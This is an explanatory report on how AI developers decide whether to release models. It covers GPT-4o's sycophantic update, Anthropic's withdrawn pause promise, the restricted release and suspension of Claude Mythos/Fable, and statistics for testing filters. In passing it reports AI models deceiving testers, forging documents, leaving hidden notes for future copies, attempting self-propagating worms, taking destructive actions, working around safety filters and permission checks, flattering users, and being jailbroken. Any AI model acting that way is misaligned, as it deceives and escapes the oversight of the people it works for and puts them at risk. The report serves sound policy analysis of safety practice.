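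Meanwhile, the pressure to please users grew. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" as the company tried to fend off Google (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). A growth target makes the promise to block bad updates harder to keep, even though it doesn't break it.

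### An earlier warning about Bing

Microsoft had a different problem with the chatbot it added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot used OpenAI's technology and sometimes called itself Sydney, an old internal code name. Within days of launch, it was insulting people, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

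Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 about a chatbot called Sydney, which had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman couldn't independently confirm that the replies were real, but they closely resembled what users saw the following February. Willison (2023) quotes another reply from the thread: "I do not need or want your feedback."

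Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The Microsoft representative on the forum didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, said Microsoft had received no complaints of this kind at all. He later conceded that a few seemed to have slipped past his staff. So the company had received the complaints by November, but there is no good evidence that the executives who approved the launch had read them.

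Microsoft had probably heard a more general warning from OpenAI. According to TechYes's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the chatbot's strange and inaccurate answers might take time.

Microsoft also had a formal review that might have caught the problem. It says that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to examine powerful models before their first release. But the New Yorker reported in 2026, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that Microsoft had not finished the mandatory safety review when it made an early ChatGPT model available to users in India. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the New Yorker's investigation. Microsoft says the board did review GPT-4 at some point, so the lapse may have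 affected only the test.

User feedback would have helped Microsoft, because people dislike being insulted and had complained about it, but the company needed to get those complaints to the right people. At OpenAI, the people in charge had the user feedback, and it misled them.

### Pressure or a vague warning?

OpenAI may have gone ahead with the GPT-4o launch despite a warning because it wanted to please users. The company was tracking how often people returned, HH did well on that measure, and the testers were overruled. Alternatively, "felt slightly off" may have been too vague to act on. Experienced testers may dislike something about most new versions, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little.

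How much the warning should have counted depends on how often the testers had objected to faulty updates and to good ones. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and the testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. If they also object to 40% of the good ones, an update they object to has about an 18% chance of having a serious fault. If they object to only 5% of the good ones, the chance is 64%.

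Even 18% would have justified a closer look. Taking a week to check whether HH flattered people would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, ChatGPT would have kept working without it, and neither the company nor the Times has mentioned a deadline that forced the launch. The vagueness of the warning is a good explanation for why OpenAI didn't cancel the update, but it doesn't explain well why the company didn't investigate before launching.

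This makes the first explanation more convincing, though it could be true even if nobody knowingly chose growth over safety. OpenAI had come to treat users' approval as evidence that a model was good, so a version that flattered users looked like an improvement.

Internal records could settle much of this. If dated Slack messages show that testers told the decision-makers plainly that HH was sycophantic, the warning wasn't too vague. Notes from the launch meeting could show whether anyone proposed a delay and why others rejected it. The testers' verdicts on earlier updates would show how often they raised false alarms, and whether OpenAI had ever held back a version that users liked. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may make some of these records public.

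## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

When OpenAI's testers disliked the GPT-4o update, they had no agreed limit to cite. A safety framework is meant to set one. Anthropic published an early and influential one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

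### How a framework turns a test result into a duty

The developer sets a capability threshold, then lists the safeguards that a model above it needs. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold and those safeguards aren't working yet, the developer must halt until they are.

A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science undergraduate, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include filters that block dangerous requests, regular attempts by testers to get around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

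A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so the tests need a margin. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer. A model that passed was supposed to stay below the threshold even if Anthropic trained it with six times as much effective compute, so that the next test would happen before the model crossed the threshold.

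The promise to pause was the part of the policy that could cost Anthropic money. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

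This kind of promise can make commercial pressure support safety work. If a model can't launch until its filters work, executives who want to release it have a reason to fund the filters. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and considers it one of the policy's successes.

### How the policy loosened before 2026

Anthropic had relaxed parts of the policy well before it dropped the promise to pause. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short during the first year. Its most recent tests were three days late. Some of them lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It then extended the testing interval to six months and stopped requiring a numerical buffer.

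Anthropic had decent reasons for both changes. Rushing tests makes them worse, and nobody knew how to predict a buffer with any confidence. But Anthropic had missed its own requirements and responded by relaxing them, which it could do without any outsider's agreement.

In May 2025, Anthropic also decided that ASL-3 security need not protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal them. It argued that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people, and that a trick for getting past the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic decided what the standard required when it already had a good idea of what it could meet.

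Another problem is that a halt tied to a threshold works only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

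### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company recommended that any developer with a sufficiently dangerous model make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but said it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

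Anthropic itself promised mainly to plan and to publish. It now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but targets it will openly grade itself against. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely because rivals' models pose the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the company's directors.

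Anthropic still promises to delay some models, depending on what its competitors are doing. The promise covers only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

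The table compares the two policies for a highly capable model whose safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Halt | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Halt | Delay until Anthropic's precautions match theirs |
| A rival at the same level is careless | Halt, unless Anthropic lowers the required safeguards | No promise to delay |
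| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Halt | No promise to delay |

In a footnote to the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. So in 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise that was already conditional. It previously had to halt unless it invoked an exception, but now it promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

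Anthropic warned that in many cases it would not know enough to tell whether one of these situations applied. The new policy contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where commercial pressure is strongest. A clear lead is also uncommon in this market.

Below the "highly capable" level, Anthropic promises to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but it no longer says it will pause if those protections prove inadequate.

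### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

Anthropic said it withdrew the promise mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

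This argument, that a rival will release anyway, is stronger for misuse than for a model that misbehaves on its own. Version 3.0 applies the same conditions about rivals to both dangers.

Anthropic also said that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid, because it couldn't specify years ahead which tests and safeguards a future model would need. That is a good reason to drop the lists but not the commitment to pause. The company could have promised to stop whenever it lacked a strong argument that the risk was contained, whatever form the argument took.

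The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly before any model had required a pause. Keeping the old text and evading it when a model did require one would have been worse. But some critics reasonably object that employees had assured them the policy was binding, and people may have joined or supported the company because they believed this. A board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens would change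 his mind. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, since the company makes it before it knows how much a pause will cost.

### Later versions and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the promise. In version 3.1, from April, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, because nothing had ever prevented it from pausing. The new sentence makes a pause a little easier to argue for inside the company but doesn't require one. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

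Two of the amendments affect when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when the remaining promises to delay apply. In April, Anthropic specified that AI capabilities as a whole would have to advance twice as fast. It would not be enough for researchers to become twice as productive. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July, covers the case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. If AI tools double the pace of progress, but that pace would have fallen by half without them, the overall pace is unchanged and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company says it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI systems, and that this has proved hard to define. The change is reasonable given that aim, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the work before any promise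 to delay takes effect.

Anthropic reports meeting some of the roadmap's goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that on 6 October 2026 the company completed a goal due by January 2027, which was to become at least as good at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Other goals were easier to meet. One, which Anthropic marked complete in April, was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than finishing them. Because Anthropic sets these goals and judges whether it has met them, they are better evidence of effort than of safety.

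On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic did pause. Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees away from the teams that build its models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

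A company can therefore pause without having promised to, even while a rival has a new model on sale. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating all weekend. Amodei didn't tie the pause to a threshold or test result, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends, so we can infer little from it about what the company would do if a test went badly and a pause might last a year. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view of the company's record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

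Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". He nevertheless asked for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would be close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would apply to every developer and Anthropic couldn't withdraw it.

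### Clauses about rivals in other frameworks

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. A staff group reviews the test results and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism at the time.

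OpenAI's conditions were that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would publicly admit the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

These conditions rule out copying the least careful company, but they still allow a company to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equivalent model whose filter stops 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filter until it stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the change added little risk, because anyone its filter failed to stop could have used the rival's model. If a third company then reasoned the same way about OpenAI, safeguards across the industry could fall a long way without any company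 believing it had made things worse.

Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its framework, which said that its adoption of the whole set of protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework of the same month, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A competitor's release of a model that enabled the same attack could therefore remove Meta's duty to stop, without any change to the framework.

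A developer may be more likely to keep a conditional promise, one that makes allowance for careless rivals, because keeping it would hurt the developer less. Conditions can also restrain rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if a careless firm loses something when the others respond. If a condition merely lets the other firms relax their precautions, it gives the careless firm no reason to change.

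OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The rewrite is a good opportunity to remove the clause about rivals or to use it more.

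### The Seoul commitments and the checks on them

The broadest promise to stop dates from May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds for risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

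Anthropic's version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that last promise, because the Seoul text makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless. But the text lets each company choose its own thresholds, and no authority decides whether a company has complied.

Outsiders have mostly checked the easier parts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It said it would finish within three months but took about six.

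In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) checked an earlier set of promises in more detail, scoring 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it kept that security secret, so the study measures openness as much as compliance.

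Neither check covers the most important promise, to stop when safeguards aren't ready. Outsiders can count published documents, but to judge whether the company kept that promise, they would need to know which models it tested, what it found, and what it did next.

### What a promise is worth if its author can rewrite it

Anthropic's case supports the claim that nobody can enforce a promise if its author can rewrite it. The company's board approved the change, and no outside body could block it. Even laws that require a developer to follow its published framework don't generally prevent it from publishing a weaker one.

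But a promise can change what a company does while the promise is in force. Anthropic says its policy led it to build protections it might otherwise have put off. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI, after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level, paused many of its Astra and cybersecurity research projects until they met a tougher security standard. This is roughly how a framework is supposed to work, though the framework may not have been the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems.

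Making a promise public does also raise the cost of breaking it, but that cost has to be large to change a decision. In the release calculation, a developer facing a 1% risk of disaster expected to gain $1.5 billion from release. A promise would stop it only if breaking that promise did more than $1.5 billion of damage to its reputation. At a 3% risk, the expected gain is $0.5 billion, so a third as much damage would be enough. Promises are therefore most likely to work when the developer was already close to stopping.

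Anthropic's reversal lost it the trust of people who had been its allies, and Amodei says many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But most of that anger was about Anthropic's part in speeding up the automation of AI research, and it's unclear how much the abandoned promise added. The reversal also didn't keep investors away from Anthropic's share sale nine months later.

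The timing probably limited the damage to Anthropic's reputation. When it changed its policy, nobody could point to a dangerous model that the old policy would have stopped. Breaking the promise just before a launch, after the model had failed a test, would have looked far worse. A developer that wanted its promises to be believed could make withdrawing them early less useful by agreeing that any weakening of its framework will apply only to models it starts training at least a year later.

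## Claude Mythos: restricted access and safeguards instead of a stop

A developer that gets a bad test result has options between cancelling the model and releasing it unchanged. It can try to fix the fault, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It can also block most customers from using the model's dangerous abilities and sell access to the rest, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models in 2026.

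### Claude Opus 4 and the advice not to deploy

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, to examine an early version of Opus 4. In a summary printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Apollo reported that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some test scenarios the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

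Anthropic released a later version instead. It said most of the behaviour occurred because the early version obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. Most of Apollo's scenarios included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training data that included harmful system prompts, and made several changes to the training.

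Apollo's tests were never run on the released version, so we don't know how it would have done on them. Anthropic tested similar scenarios itself and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. That may be right, but repeating Apollo's tests would have been the obvious way to check.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, its ASL-3 protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards were not a response to Apollo's warning, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from deceiving the company using it. Anthropic responded to Apollo's warning by retraining the model, and it alone judged whether the retraining had worked.

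### What the tests of Mythos found

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its Project Glasswing programme limited access to selected companies that defend or maintain important software. The main worry was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that skill independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

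Ten attempts are too few to pin down the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. This hardly matters for a decision on release, because a single success proves that the model can complete the attack. How far the result applies to real networks is less clear. AISI gave the model access to the test network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

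In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a release decision based on the April results would have been out of date within weeks.

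### One model, two products

In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to offer everyone a model as capable as Mythos once it had strong enough safeguards. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it decided its safeguards were strong enough and released a new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has filters that hand most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking filters, was available only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

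Anthropic had some good evidence that the filters worked. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and didn't find one. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

The tests also produced a worrying result in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how six teams used Mythos 5 to design defences against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise, although with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance about one time in five. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapons, but admitted that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It responded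 to this doubt by adding filters, as it had with Opus 4.

Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if the filters blocked too much. It chose to annoy some customers rather than wait until the filters were precise. This is a much better way to save time than launching with filters that miss things.

One safeguard limited Fable's help with building advanced AI models, and Anthropic did not tell users when it applied. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", a phrase from the headline of Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to an Opus model.

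### Why safeguards are easier to sell than a stop

According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger the filters, so the company could keep most of the revenue from a release. The release calculation shows why releasing with filters appeals to a developer that cares only about money.

In that example, prompt release was worth $2 billion, the risk of disaster was 1%, and a disaster would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone together $500 billion. Suppose a filter drives away 5% of the revenue, or $0.1 billion, and removes 90% of the risk. The developer's expected loss falls from $0.5 billion to $0.05 billion, so the filter saves it more than the lost revenue. The expected harm to everyone falls from $5 billion to $0.5 billion, so the release is now worth the risk even for a developer that counts all the harm.

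Now suppose the filter removes only half the risk. The developer still saves $0.25 billion by spending $0.1 billion, so it adds the filter and releases the model. But the expected harm to everyone is $2.5 billion, more than the $1.9 billion the release brings in. A selfish developer therefore has a reason to add cheap safeguards, but not to wait until they are good enough.

### The 19-day suspension

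Three days after the launch, at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown.

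The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its security concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

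Anthropic considered this a minor finding. All eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in downplaying the finding, and most of what outsiders know about the order comes from Anthropic. However, the company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

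The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. The filter and the promises probably both helped, though TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* attributes the government's decision to the promises, while Anthropic's own account focuses more on the filter.

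This was a real stop, and an outside authority imposed it on a company that objected. But the finding behind it looks much weaker than AISI's April results, which had led to no government order. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably an exaggeration, but Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely. If a narrow one was enough to take Fable off the market, it's hard to see why the government was content with the launch.

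Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would be most useful if governments and developers agreed beforehand which score justifies a withdrawal.

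### How each measure works and how it can fail

Vetted access keeps a model away from most of the people who would misuse it, while letting defenders use its full capabilities. This depends on every approved organisation, and everyone there who can log in, keeping the model secure. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such lapse in a year would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A developer under pressure to sell will want to give more organisations access, and Anthropic plans to keep adding partners.

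Vetting customers doesn't help much with misalignment, because a model can misbehave for an honest customer. Anthropic's 2026 system card says Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Wider access also puts the model in more places where such behavior could matter. Because Fable was going on general release, Anthropic also assessed the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. It still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low.

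Filters are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same thing, so Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. This was meant to ensure that a request slightly beyond what the filters were meant to allow would still be far from the most dangerous ones.

This caution blocks many harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 of the 100 malicious requests in a million, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Nearly all the customers it blocks therefore have a legitimate complaint. After Fable's return, a benchmarking group called BridgeMind said that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the new filter kept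 interrupting. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported the figures without independent confirmation.

After launch, a developer can therefore face renewed commercial pressure, this time to loosen the filters. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it kept Fable's safeguards but relaxed the rules on some work with vulnerabilities in source code. This was probably reasonable, because Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. But many reasonable exceptions could together leave a filter that stops very little, so there is good reason to retest the whole filter after each change.

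In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer learn from real use. But the early users aren't representative of the later ones, so two months without incident among vetted security companies is weak evidence of what criminals will try. The last stage can also be very large. Anthropic released Fable to the general public on the model's first day, and said three days later that it had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people.

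Monitoring is meant to catch what the filters miss. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread across many requests that look innocent individually. The company says this policy hurts its relationships with customers. Monitoring works best against someone who needs many attempts. It comes too late if the person needs only one answer, and the developer can't see what happens to code once somebody has copied it.

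If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the developer can withdraw the model. The June suspension showed how quickly a company can do this, but it was clumsy. An order about foreigners left Americans without the model too, including security teams that had just been given Mythos 5 to protect their software, though they could still use other Anthropic models. Each month that customers build their work around a model makes withdrawing it more expensive, so executives are likely to want stronger evidence before they do so.

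All these measures depend on the weights staying with the developer. Anthropic admits that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were prioritising this. Cancelling the release would not have removed this danger, because the weights would still have been on Anthropic's computers.

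### Testing with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test a model before and after adding safeguards, try to defeat the safeguards in the second set of tests, and report both sets of results. The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why these steps are necessary.

| Test | Result on hacking | What remains unknown |
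|---|---|---|
| Without filters | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits | Whether the public version is safe |
| With filters, no attempt to defeat them | No progress on the tasks | Whether the filters hold against an attacker |
| With filters, testers trying to defeat them | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Whether someone better or more patient would find one |

If Anthropic had tested Fable only with the filters on, the model would have seemed no more dangerous than Opus 4.8, and nobody would have known how much harm it could do if the filters failed or someone stole the weights. Testing only without them would have shown that the model was dangerous, but not whether the filters made it safe enough to sell. Developers also need the results without safeguards to decide how reliable the safeguards must be. A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts may be fine for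 a model that can provide little more than textbook information, but far too weak for one that can take over a company's network.

A before-and-after comparison is only informative if the test stays the same. In the Opus 4 case, Apollo tested the model before the fix and Anthropic used different tests afterwards, so an improvement could have come from the retraining or from an easier test.

### How many clean runs are enough

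Suppose a developer allows a model to launch if it completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, such as the filter letting a dangerous request through. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so after a clean test the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, n clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

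This is much less reassuring when the model is widely used. At a million runs a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A developer that will accept at most F failures in R daily runs needs about 3R/F test runs without a failure. For a limit of 10 failures in a million daily runs, that is 300,000 test runs.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a small test. While monitoring its own use of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 300 runs would have only about a 3% chance of catching this behaviour, but a million runs a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

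Retesting weakens the rule. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test. If the developer retests after each failure, making only changes that don't help, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 22%. A developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to keep trying. It should report the failed attempts along with the successful one, and require more clean runs after each failure.

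The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and are independent. Three hundred variations on the same ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for the requests on which the filter fails. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is almost useless for predicting how often attackers will succeed, which is why Anthropic also pays people to attack its filters. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of searching is useful evidence, but nobody can use it to calculate the probability that one exists.

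Most of those 10,000 daily failures might be harmless, giving somebody information they could have found in a library. A sensible rule would set F according to how bad the failures are, allowing thousands a day for mild ones and practically none for help with a pandemic virus. For the worst harms, no affordable number of test runs is enough, so the developer has to rely on several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.

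### Did restriction prevent harm or postpone it?

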